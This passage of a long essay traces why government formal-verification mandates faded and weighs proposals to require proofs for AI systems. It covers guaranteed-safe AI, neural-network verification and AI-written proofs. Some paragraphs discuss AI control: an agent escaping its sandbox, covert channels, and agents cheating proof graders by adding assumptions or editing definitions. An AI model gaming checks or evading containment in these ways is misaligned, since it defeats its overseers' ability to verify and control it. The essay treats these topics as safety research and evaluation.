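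The likely reasons are that buyers didn't insist on verification, proof and evaluation were expensive and slow, users didn't need the property that was proved, tools and specialists were scarce, and technology outpaced the rules. All of these could be true at once, and some contribute to others. But each leads us to expect different evidence, and the records of the two mandates fit some much better than others.

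### Buyers who did not insist

If weak demand was to blame, vendors should have verified their products wherever a buyer made it a real condition of purchase and avoided it elsewhere. Much of the record fits this pattern. American officials required strong security in their tenders and then waived the requirement, and the British ministry bought aircraft whose software was built to other organisations' rules. Schaefer recalls that he and his colleagues could not persuade even the director of the evaluation centre that ran the American ratings, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the centre's own list.

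One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require a B2 system because only Multics had the rating at the time, and the officer considered the requirement anticompetitive. By that reasoning, buyers couldn't require a rating until several vendors had it, but vendors had little reason to pay for an evaluation until buyers required the rating.

Some buyers, though, asked for more than they needed. Schaefer says that a large number of contracts specified A1, many of them for sites where every user was cleared for almost everything on the machine and a B1 system would have been enough. At least one demanded A2, a class that appeared only in drafts, so that the system wouldn't become obsolete. His staff had to persuade these customers to accept less, partly because the list of evaluated products had nothing above B2 yet and there was no evaluated A1 system to buy.

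After the 1987 policy, an official could hardly buy an operating system without a class C2 rating, and vendors complied. They had completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and another 20 by 1998. But C2 cost vendors little and required no proof. Lipner thinks it an open question whether vendors would have added the same features anyway. The rating also covered less than officials might have assumed. In 1996, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Windows NT held its C2 rating only on stand-alone machines with the floppy drives disabled. An agency that connected such a machine to its office network had followed the purchasing policy but was running an unrated configuration.

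C2 therefore shows that vendors respond to a purchasing rule when compliance is cheap. Only a few projects offer evidence about expensive ratings. The Defense Department needed Blacker for its own network, the British ministry required the whole of Def Stan 00-55 on SHOLIS, and both suppliers finished the formal work. Honeywell and Digital built their systems without committed buyers. Honeywell's SCOMP never broke even, and Digital cancelled its kernel. A committed buyer wasn't always enough, since the Defense Department also cancelled Autodin II, but no supplier on record made money from high assurance without one.

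### Cost and delay

In 1967 Bernard Peters of the NSA told a conference that a properly designed monitor, the core of a secure operating system, would probably cost at most 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that about 25 years later, people in the industry saw a vicious circle of high prices and small sales.

Invented figures show how the circle runs. Suppose 300 customers would buy a machine at $50,000, the formal work and evaluation add a fixed $3 million, and each extra $10,000 on the price halves the number of buyers:

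    300 buyers:  $50,000 + $3m ÷ 300  =  $60,000,  at which 150 buy
    150 buyers:  $50,000 + $3m ÷ 150  =  $70,000,  at which  75 buy
     75 buyers:  $50,000 + $3m ÷ 75   =  $90,000,  at which  19 buy
     19 buyers:  $50,000 + $3m ÷ 19   ≈  $208,000

No price covers the cost. If a government pays the $3 million itself, in a development contract, the circle never starts.

Delay did as much damage as price. By Schaefer's account, evaluators took anywhere from weeks to years to decide what unclear wording meant, and vendors often needed the answer before they could settle on an architecture. The decisions also tended to add requirements, which was known as "criteria creep". Some vendors cancelled products because the hardware had gone out of date in the meantime. Evaluators had no clear point at which to stop checking, so in at least two evaluations, one for A1 and one for B2, Schaefer pressed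 senior managers to break a stalemate.

Those burdens came from evaluation as a whole, and proof was only part of it. Lipner's counts give a rough way to separate proof from the rest. The steep fall comes between B1 (28 evaluations) and B2 (six), where vendors first had to restructure their systems and look for covert channels. If proof had been the main obstacle, the fall should have come between B3 and A1, where the verified specification became compulsory. The numbers are small and include repeats, and Honeywell chose B3 over A1 to avoid more formal work. Still, most vendors had dropped out well before they reached the proof.

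The British record gives this explanation less support. On SHOLIS, proof took far less effort than unit testing. Proof became very expensive when it had to be added after the software was written, as at Sizewell B. Bidders could reasonably fear a cost that nobody could predict, but there is no published case of a supplier who tried the whole standard and found the cost ruinous.

Defence ministries often buy late and expensive equipment when they believe they need it. High cost can explain why a vendor relying on uncertain future sales gave up, but it explains a government's refusal to pay only if the government didn't want the result very much.

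### A property that most users did not need

A1 vendors mostly proved that a system kept secrets from people without the clearance to see them. Banks were the most obvious civilian customers, but MacKenzie and Pottinger say that banks cared less about secrecy than about integrity, meaning that nobody could alter data without permission. The Bell–LaPadula rules, which let Cole ruin a flight plan that he can't read, would let him do the same to a ledger.

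The drafters had expected businesses to want the military's labels. Staff at the evaluation centre called class B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" because they thought vendors would start there and move to higher classes as customers asked for more. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers did not require mandatory controls and would not use them. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), high development costs and the small number of users kept these controls out of commercial products.

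The property did not help on many military machines either. Schaefer points out that when everyone on a computer works at the same security level, A1's formal assurances do nothing to control how information moves among them. He adds that an A1 design without labels or the recovery requirements could be compromised by the viruses and worms then spreading by email.

Some users needed this property. At the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon, programmers with Secret clearances wrote models that analysts ran on Top Secret data. Lipner cites informal reports that the labels on Multics were useful there. So the Orange Book addressed a real problem, but few organisations had it.

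Def Stan 00-55 largely avoided this mistake because its companion standard made analysts start from the accidents that a particular machine could cause. Analysts could still choose the wrong requirement, but no supplier or ministry official is on record giving that as a reason to avoid proof.

### Too few tools and specialists

If a shortage of tools and people kept verification from spreading, projects should have stalled at the proofs, and use should have widened once the tools improved.

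The shortage seems to have been decisive for code proof in the United States, since it made class A2 unattainable. The evidence is mixed for design proof, because the tools were poor but four systems still earned the A1 rating.

Evaluators were scarce too. Schaefer recalls that the few people with years of experience in computer security worked mostly in universities and research organisations, and that many of them would rather build a system than "look over someone else's shoulder". The centre and its contractors hired new graduates and trained them. Vendors complained that these evaluators knew less than the engineers whose work they were judging.

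A shortage of tools doesn't fit the timing in Britain, where the ministry dropped its requirement in 2004, after the SPARK tools and faster computers had made code proof far less tedious. Tools for Z lagged behind, so the critics of 1991 had a point about half the work, but there is no evidence that the ministry relaxed the rule because suppliers couldn't get a prover.

The shortage of specialists was also partly a result of weak demand, since few engineers will spend years learning a skill that only one contract in the country requires. If the Ministry of Defence had enforced 00-55 for a decade, it might have created the specialists it lacked, and the shortage was one reason it didn't enforce the standard. Neither government enforced its rule for long on many projects, so nobody knows whether sustained enforcement would have worked.

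### Rules that technology overtook

The Orange Book was written for large computers that many people shared. In 1972, James Anderson's panel had already predicted, in a passage that Schaefer quotes, that computers would become "effectively 'free'" and that each user who needed separating could then have one. The panel still wanted secure systems, because users would go on sharing data. But part of the $100 million a year it hoped to save was money the Air Force spent on extra hardware to keep classifications apart. As computers got cheaper, it cost less to avoid the problem by buying separate machines.

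After August 1983 the centre's managers made no more changes to the Orange Book on their own initiative, because reopening the text would have delayed its adoption as a Defense Department standard. Schaefer and his colleagues therefore had to defend criteria they knew were flawed.

One of those flaws would have caused KVM/370 to fail evaluation, though the drafters had used this kernel for IBM machines as an example of class A1. It ran several virtual machines and kept them apart, but it couldn't identify the person acting inside each one. Lower classes required control over individuals, and each class included the requirements of those below it. Schaefer says KVM/370 would have met A1's demands on architecture and proof but received a D, the grade for products that fail.

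But technology mainly overtook the kind of computer the drafters had in mind. The Orange Book let vendors choose their own formal model, and Honeywell used noninterference in LOCK. Three of the four systems with A1 ratings were network products. The centre also published an interpretation that applied its criteria to networks, although Schaefer and others argued that nobody yet knew enough about building secure networks.

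This explanation is weaker still for 00-55. The 1989 draft's ban on distributed processing would have become outdated, but the formal methods the standard required were improving while the ministry was losing interest in them. The bigger change was that the ministry bought more ready-made components built to civil rules.

### Disputed verdicts on the Orange Book

Lipner finds it hard to call the Orange Book anything but a failure at creating a rich supply of high-assurance systems with mandatory controls. In 2014 he could name only one still on sale, a descendant of SCOMP. He thinks the Orange Book did better at getting ordinary vendors to add security features. The drawbacks he lists include years of research and engineering devoted to mandatory controls and their formal models, excessive documents, and features that customers never used. He concludes that the negatives appear to outweigh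 the positives overall, though international cooperation on evaluation might yet shift the balance.

Roger Schell, who had pressed for security kernels since the early 1970s, disagreed. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), he and Paul Karger, who had worked on Digital's VAX kernel, looked back at their attack on Multics for the Air Force. They had planted a trap door, a hidden way past the system's protection, in the copy of Multics that its developers used at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless and hinted at it in their published report, but nobody found it until about a year later, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message. Testers are unlikely to trigger a trap door that responds only to a secret password. Karger and Schell concluded that governments needed systems built around a verifiable kernel.

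They argued that engineers had shown by 2002 that this could work. Digital had run a full commercial operating system on a kernel designed for A1, and the GEMSOS kernel had been used on the open internet. Vendors said customers wouldn't pay, and customers said vendors had never offered them the choice.

They make a good case for class A1 as a whole but a weaker one for proof. A design proof wouldn't reveal a trap door that somebody had added to the code. A1 defended against that mostly through its rules on configuration control and trusted distribution. Digital also never finished the design proof for its kernel.

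In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005), Bell, the model's co-inventor, credits the model and the engineering work that went with it with "security principles that endure today". The principles may have endured even though nearly all the products are gone.

Schaefer thinks the government had to publish something like the Orange Book in the 1980s because vendors wouldn't build trusted systems without a fixed standard, and he still prefers its few ordered classes to the Common Criteria. But he blames the slow, overcautious evaluations for driving vendors away. He believes more A1 products might have appeared if the Orange Book had made clear which requirements mattered most.

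Each of these men had a stake in the story. Lipner decided to cancel the VAX kernel and later created Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a different route to safer software. Schell worked for Aesec, the company behind GEMSOS. Schaefer had helped write the criteria, but by the time he judged them he was at a firm called Books With a Past.

Lipner and his critics disagree mainly about whether customers ever had a fair chance to buy secure systems. Multics is the closest thing to a test of this. Honeywell shipped its security enhancements to every Multics customer as part of the standard product, so application developers had to make their programs work with labels. Other vendors sold such features as an option, and Karger and Schell say that many application developers didn't know the option existed. Multics still didn't spread, but it ran on hardware that was less popular than cheaper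 IBM and Digital machines, so this doesn't settle the question. The critics are right that vendors could build such systems, but the record supports Lipner on whether the rating got them to do it.

### Where proof did take hold

Elsewhere, some organisations adopted formal methods and kept using them.

The Paris transport operator RATP opened the driverless metro Line 14 in 1998. Its supplier, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers refine a specification into code and prove each step. RATP paid for this as the customer, and it would have had to answer for a collision. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, played a smaller part. It highly recommends formal methods at the top two safety integrity levels but accepts other combinations of techniques. Many signalling firms have met the same standard without proof, so the standard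 alone can't explain why Matra used it on Line 14.

Smart card makers paid for verification and recovered the money in the price of their cards. Spread over three million cards, the hypothetical $3 million comes to a dollar each. Makers also had a strong reason to find mistakes early, since they can't easily correct a chip after the card has been issued. Rules mattered more here, because banks and governments often require a Common Criteria certificate. Most cards are certified at levels that require little or no formal proof, but a few makers, including Gemalto, have done the formal work for the highest level.

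In 2011 engineers at Amazon Web Services began to specify parts of their storage and database systems in a notation called TLA+. A program then searched the possible states of a small version of each design for errors, which is a formal method but not a proof. The company has since proved properties of some of its code. It paid for this work itself, and no government rule required it. Amazon runs the service and bears much of the cost of a failure. It can also repeat automated checks whenever the code changes, which partly answers Peter Neumann's complaint that a system has changed by the time anyone finishes verifying it.

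In each case the organisation that paid for the work either expected to suffer if the system failed or could spread the cost over a huge number of sales. Neither was true of Honeywell or Digital. But these successes were picked out afterwards, and nobody has counted the railways, card makers and internet companies that tried formal methods and gave up.

### Causes by case

In this table, "strong" means that participants or documents connect the cause to a decision that stopped or limited verification. "Weak" means that the cause only partly fits the record.

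| Cause | Orange Book, class A1 | Def Stan 00-55 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers did not insist | Strong: officials waived requirements, and vendors stopped for lack of sales | Strong: only SHOLIS is known to have met the full standard |
| Proof and evaluation made products late and dear | Strong for evaluation, weaker for proof itself | Weak: suppliers couldn't predict the cost, but proof was a small share of SHOLIS |
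| The property proved was not the one users needed | Strong: few users outside the military wanted labels | No evidence |
| Too few tools and skilled people | Strong for code proof, weak for design proof | Weak: the ministry dropped the rule after the tools had improved |
| The rules fixed a method that technology overtook | Strong for the kind of computer, weak for proof | Weak: purchasing changed more than the method did |

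## Proposals to require proof for AI systems

Neither defence ministry now requires proof, but since 2023 some AI researchers have argued that it is the best or even the only way to control very capable AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that it is the only way. They want developers to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, so that it provably meets human-written requirements.

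They reason that an AI system's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so nobody has to understand how the system thinks. People can instead define formal "guardrails" around what it may do, and even a system that nobody understands "can be required to provide safety proofs" for each action it recommends. This is plausible because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and the checker doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

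### A model, a rule and a checker

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the idea a definition. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three things:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, relative to the model.

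Suppose a cheap centrifuge has no speed sensor, and an AI system decides how long to wait after each run before it opens the door. The drum starts at 3,000 revolutions a minute (rpm), and the engineers believe that the brake slows it by at least 50 rpm every second:

    model:   speed after t seconds  ≤  3,000 − 50t   (until the drum stops)
    rule:    the bolt opens only when the speed is 0

    AI proposes 65 seconds:   3,000 − 50 × 65 = −250    the drum has stopped: accept
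    AI proposes 45 seconds:   3,000 − 50 × 45 =  750    it may still be turning: refuse

The verifier doesn't check how the AI system arrived at 65. But if the brake has worn and now slows the drum by only 40 rpm a second, the drum is still turning at 400 rpm when the door opens, even though the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for models that err on the safe side where this is feasible. If the engineers assume that the brake slows the machine by only 30 rpm a second, the earliest permitted time becomes 100 seconds. The machine is then safe even with a badly worn brake, but every run takes 40 seconds longer than the original model allowed. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. If the brake performs worse than 30 rpm a second on one run in a million, the door opens too early on at most one run in a million, provided that estimate is correct and nothing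 else goes wrong.

The world model doesn't have to describe the whole world. It has to cover every effect that matters to the specification.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public investment in this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Its original plan, from early 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI's output through only with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that working examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

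That plan changed in late 2025, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for adapting AI models to the work and put the money into software tools for modelling and proof. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026, Ammann, the current programme director, says ARIA changed course because general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the pace of progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

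The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, the autumn 2026 call offers teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate team will attack each product. The application deadline was 31 October, and ARIA planned to notify applicants on 30 November. It had not yet named the teams it chose from an earlier call. The programme ends in 2027.

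None of this work is a mandate. ARIA pays people to try proof but doesn't require it. Dalrymple and colleagues define a kind of system that nobody is obliged to build. Tegmark and Omohundro come closer to calling for a rule, but an operator could impose theirs without legislation. For example, a power company could refuse to act on an AI system's advice without a proof. Of the three, ARIA's hope for agreement on gatekeepers came closest to a policy that would bind AI developers, but ARIA no longer relies on it.

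### What a verifier can prove about a neural network

A proof about each action does not cover the AI system itself. Some researchers instead try to prove properties of the neural network, a large formula that uses adjustable numbers (parameters) to turn an input into an output.

Consider a network with one input and two internal units. It reads the drum's speed *x*, in thousands of rpm, and sets the braking force *y*:

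    h1 = max(0, x)
    h2 = max(0, x − 1)
    y  = h1 − h2

The engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 for any speed from 0 to 2. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. *h1* lies between 0 and 2 and *h2* between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This limit is above 1.5, so the proof fails. The limit is too high because the method combined the largest *h1* with the smallest *h2*, and no single speed produces both.

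The verifier then splits the problem at *x* = 1. Below 1, *h2* is 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. Above 1, both units are active, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The force therefore does not exceed 1 at any speed in the range.

Each unit of this kind has two cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Practical tools avoid checking most of these by calculating bounds that hold for many combinations at once, and they consider a unit's two cases separately only where the bounds are too loose.

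An annual competition measures how far this goes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of July 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must prove the property or produce an input that breaks it. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
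|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The controller keeps the simulated drone stable |
| Filter for chatbot questions | About 4,000 | Every point in a small region gets the same label |
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | About 13,000 | The advice obeys one of ten rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives tiny changes to an image |
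| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and 150,528 input values |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. But 1,080 of the problems, almost a third, concern the tiny chatbot filter, and only 18 concern VGG-16. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of how the tool performs on large networks.

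Of the networks on the list, the transformers are the most similar to today's chatbots. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make the problems feasible. The two networks correctly label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images, and the property concerns changes of at most 1/255 of the full range in each colour value.

For an image *x*, a network *f* and a limit ε, that property is:

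    for every x' with |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i:   label(f(x')) = label(f(x))

A robustness proof shows that the label doesn't change, but not that the label is right. If the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit, a verifier can prove that it does so reliably. The competition problems avoid this by starting from images with known labels, but a deployed network has to classify images that nobody has labelled.

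The proof for the chatbot filter has a different gap, since it does not cover every way a user might phrase a question. The filter is meant to recognise when somebody asks a bot whether it is human. A language model turns each question into 30 numbers, which the filter classifies. For each question in their data, the designers generated rewordings, drew a box around the resulting points, and sought a proof that the filter classifies every point in the box the same way. The proof does not cover the language model, and a question that lands outside the box gets no guarantee.

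Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks then perform worse at their main task. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained this way on a standard set of small photographs, labels 57 percent of them correctly. For 35 percent, the label is proven to stay correct when each pixel value changes by up to 8/255 of its range. Networks not trained this way label well over 90 percent correctly.

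#### Language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The aim is to certify that the model's choice of next token (roughly, the next word) stays the same when the numbers representing the text shift very slightly. The researchers multiplied the calculated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, they certified 54 percent of the samples at a shift of 0.002, but some certificates were wrong in the trials. With a factor of 2, none were wrong in the trials, but they certified only 40 percent.

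Choosing a safety factor because the errors stopped appearing is ordinary engineering practice, but it is weaker than a proof. The shifts also don't correspond to edits a user could make, because changing a word moves the numbers much further. Today's large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and users can type anything.

#### Mistakes by the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such results, partly because of a late bug, while the winner had one. The tools treat numbers as exact but computers round them, so the organisers had to decide what to do about counterexamples that work only within a rounding error.

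The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote it in two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University. Vibecheck has not been proved correct, and neither have most of its rivals. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, smaller program can check, so that only the checker has to be trusted. Regulators who accepted a result from one of today's tools without such a proof would have to decide whether to trust the tool itself, as the American centre did when it had to endorse verification tools before relying on them.

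### What people can prove about the software around it

An AI system also runs on ordinary software, which controls what files it can open and what machines it can reach, and checks whether anyone has approved its next step. Verification has a much better record with this kind of software. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) cites Amazon's use of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, on the code that decides who may do what in its cloud service, and Intel's use of it on encryption libraries. Ammann points to seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. In a US defence research programme called HACMS, systems built with such components, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by friendly hackers.

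The arrangement resembles the security kernel of the 1970s, with an AI agent in place of Cole's Trojan horse. If the kernel is correct, the agent can't read *route* however clever it is, because the proof doesn't depend on anything about the agent.

The old limits also apply to AI agents. A proof about access doesn't cover what an agent does with the access it has, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a damaging message. An agent could also pass information through covert channels, and a capable one might find channels that its designers missed.

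### AI systems that write proofs

Verifying ordinary software used to take scarce specialists a long time. If AI systems can do the work, this obstacle shrinks, and measurements from the past two years suggest that it is shrinking quickly.

DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore hints removed from 782 verified programs so that the verifier accepts them again. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, reports that the best score rose from about 68 percent in the original study to about 89 percent for the strongest single model in a later one. *AxDafny* (2026) then reached 92.7 percent with a system using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

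Filling in hints is the easiest kind of proof work. In Rocq (formerly Coq), a program for writing and checking proofs, a person or an AI system has to supply the whole argument. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that earlier automatic systems proved between 12 and 48 percent of the theorems they attempted. *RAIN* (2026) reports over 90 percent on a collection of proofs published after the AI model it used was released, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The theorems differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that wide probably reflects real progress.

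#### Whole projects

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on larger pieces of work. The researchers converted 43 real software projects into Lean, another proof language, and wrote 2,705 specifications for them. In the main test, an agent had to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. The agents tended to work on each specification separately, but the hard projects needed intermediate results shared across specifications.

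The agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification and was easier to prove. This is sensible if the specification covers everything that matters. AxDafny shows what can happen when it does not. It produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers converted these solutions to another language and ran the original tests, six passed, 44 took too long and two used too much memory. The specifications required correct answers but did not limit running time. The conversion may also have slowed the programs, so six probably understates how many solutions were efficient enough.

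Vero also guards against cheating. An agent could add the statement to be proved as a new assumption, or edit a definition to make the theorem trivial. The grader therefore copies only the permitted parts of the agent's work into a clean version of the project and rejects unapproved assumptions. A government that accepted AI-written proofs would need similar controls.

#### Who writes the specification?

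Except for one kind of task, all these tests begin with a specification that somebody has already written. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied cases where no specification had been written, starting from 500 real bug reports in Python projects. For each, they produced a formal specification of the correct behaviour, a fix in a language that a verifier can check, and assumptions about the existing functions that the fix calls. They confirmed that the fixed version passed the verifier and the buggy one failed. AI systems and test programs then tried to find faults in the specifications and assumptions.

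One report concerned a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's boundary and each side of the boundary to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing a boundary so large that the histogram would be too small to read.

Ma and colleagues then gave the bug reports to Claude Opus 4.8, under different conditions:

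| What the AI system had | Bugs it fixed |
|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 85.0% |
| The report, with an instruction to write its own specification and prove the fix | No improvement |
| The report and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |

About a quarter of the fixes that passed every ordinary test were still wrong for some input, so proof against a good specification caught mistakes that testing had missed. But only 56 percent of the specifications the AI system wrote for itself passed the researchers' audit. The usual fault in those that failed was that they covered only part of the required behaviour.

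The paper also reports that 51 percent of specifications failed the audit for bugs the system fixed, and 92 percent for bugs it did not. These figures can't describe the same set as the 56 percent, because if at least 51 percent fail in both groups, at most 49 percent can pass overall. Perhaps the researchers audited different samples. Either way, roughly half of the specifications were unsound or incomplete, on tasks where the intended behaviour was limited to fixing one bug.

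Automating proof may also remove one of its benefits. On SHOLIS, the engineers found some faults just by working out what the specification meant, and nobody has to do that if an AI system writes the proof. Vero recovered part of this benefit by letting agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, as *BadUnlock* is when the machine is running. This exposed several errors that the human reviewers had missed, but it would not expose a specification that is consistent and describes the wrong thing.

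People still do much of the work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes how researchers verified more than thirty published algorithms with Claude Code, using a ten-step process that includes human review. In some cases the verifier accepted each part of a program separately but failed on the whole program, and the researchers had to restructure the proofs.

The evidence now indicates that AI systems can do much of the work of proving code correct for modest programs with good specifications. None of these studies gives an effort figure that we could compare with SHOLIS's 19 person-years, and none covers a complete safety-critical system, including its sensors, compiler and timing.

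### Objections and replies

#### Nobody has an accurate model of the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he says, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees about the real world. He finds it puzzling that advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

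Hatfield-Dodds says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that proving what a molecule will do in the body would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers can't yet say what much of human RNA does.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can be crude if it errs towards caution and includes every relevant effect. This works for the centrifuge because only the drum's speed matters and a pessimistic assumption about the brake adds 40 seconds. For an unfamiliar molecule, the pessimistic assumption is that it might kill people, so the verifier would reject every unfamiliar molecule.

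A laboratory could avoid having to prove claims about biology by proving something narrower, for example that its DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list. This is a claim about software, and verifiers work well on those. Someone would still have to decide which sequences to approve, and researchers could not make a new one until it was approved.

Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs. If the centrifuge's floor is still vibrating 65 seconds after the motor stops, the model of the brake is wrong, and a monitor can keep the door shut. Monitoring helps when it can detect such an error before harm occurs.

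#### Nobody can write "harm" as a formula

Engineers can state a safety requirement such as "the door must never be unlocked while the machine runs" in one line because they know which accident they want to prevent. Such a requirement is harder to write for a general assistant, which answers questions from anybody on any subject. The same explanation of how a poison works might help a nurse or a murderer, and the text alone doesn't determine which of them it will help.

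The usual reply is to restrict the proof to settings where people can agree on limits. Ammann's examples include balancing an electricity grid and managing a supply chain. She proposes specifications such as a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, and she wants the people affected to help choose the limits. This is reasonable for an electricity grid, whose operators already write rules about measurable quantities. The restriction leaves out the general assistants that most people use, and Ma and colleagues' results suggest that even narrow specifications will often be incomplete if AI systems write them unaided.

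#### No general test for harmful programs exists

A paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, uses a classic result from the theory of computation. Take any program P and consider:

    run P
    then unlock the door while the drum is turning

A program that simulates another program P and then does something harmful does harm exactly when P finishes. A procedure that could decide whether any given program does harm could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

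The result is correct, but a gatekeeper doesn't need such a procedure, because it can refuse any program that lacks a proof. This will exclude some harmless programs, but developers can write theirs in a form that is easy to prove, as SPARK programmers do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, objects to press accounts that treated the paper as showing that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. It points out that such a conclusion would also undermine the established field of formal verification.

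The more serious version of the objection is practical. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI would never stray far from its original goals. He suspects that any design simple enough to prove would need an infeasible amount of computing power. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid part of this problem by proving properties of the system's actions. Goertzel also warns that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant if the theory is revised, but a component missing from the model, such as a brake, is more likely to cause trouble.

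#### Developers would choose something else

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but says this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. A developer who offered only verified tools would lose to competitors with generally capable systems. ARIA's experience fits this. It planned to show that a gatekeeper was safer than offering general-purpose AI directly, but developers released more powerful general-purpose systems while the programme was still getting started.

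Some advocates accept that formal methods have spread slowly but argue that circumstances have changed, because attackers are becoming stronger and AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics. The evidence above supports the second claim for software. But better provers do little to answer Dickson's objection, since proving theorems faster adds no information about the brake. They also don't give a developer a reason to accept restrictions that its rivals avoid.

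### What the law asks for

A legal duty could give every developer that reason, but the main AI laws don't impose one. They mostly require tests, documents and reports.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. Its separate rules for high-risk uses require risk management, testing and technical documentation. Neither set of rules requires a proof, though a supplier could include one in its evidence.

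Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on written safety plans and incident reports.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices match the Californian law and the European code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers risk assessment, security, incident response and advice from outside experts. OpenAI says its approach draws on management standards such as ISO 42001. A developer can do everything such a document describes without a formal specification.

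In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. OpenAI also proposed safety cases that month, the kind of argument that British defence suppliers have had to write for years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses the use of safety cases for the most advanced AI systems.

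An outsider judges different things in a safety case and in an audit. If a developer promises to test before each release whether its AI agent can escape from the restricted computer it runs on, an auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests and reported them honestly. A developer that promised only weak tests can therefore pass the audit with weak tests.

In a safety case, the developer would have to argue that the agent can't get out. The evidence might include a proof that the isolation software blocks every unapproved connection, a record of a team's attempts to break it, and a plan for shutting the agent down if both turn out to be wrong. The reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, which takes more skill than checking records.

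In a safety case, proof would naturally support the claim about the isolation software. A law that required safety cases would still let the developer offer more testing instead, unless it also required proof.

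## Drafting a proof requirement for AI

Suppose you work in a health ministry and have to write a rule requiring proof for an infusion pump, a machine that pushes a drug from a bag into a patient's vein. This pump delivers morphine, which relieves pain but can stop breathing if the dose is too high. Every minute, an AI system reads the patient's chart and measurements and requests a dose. A small conventional program, the dose limiter, sits between the AI system and the motor and cuts any request above a set limit.

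You have nine choices to make before you can write the clauses, and the defence mandates offer a warning about each.

### Which component?

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply the methods of aircraft safety to AI. They first ask, "What is the system?" Here, the answer could be the whole pump, the AI system or the limiter.

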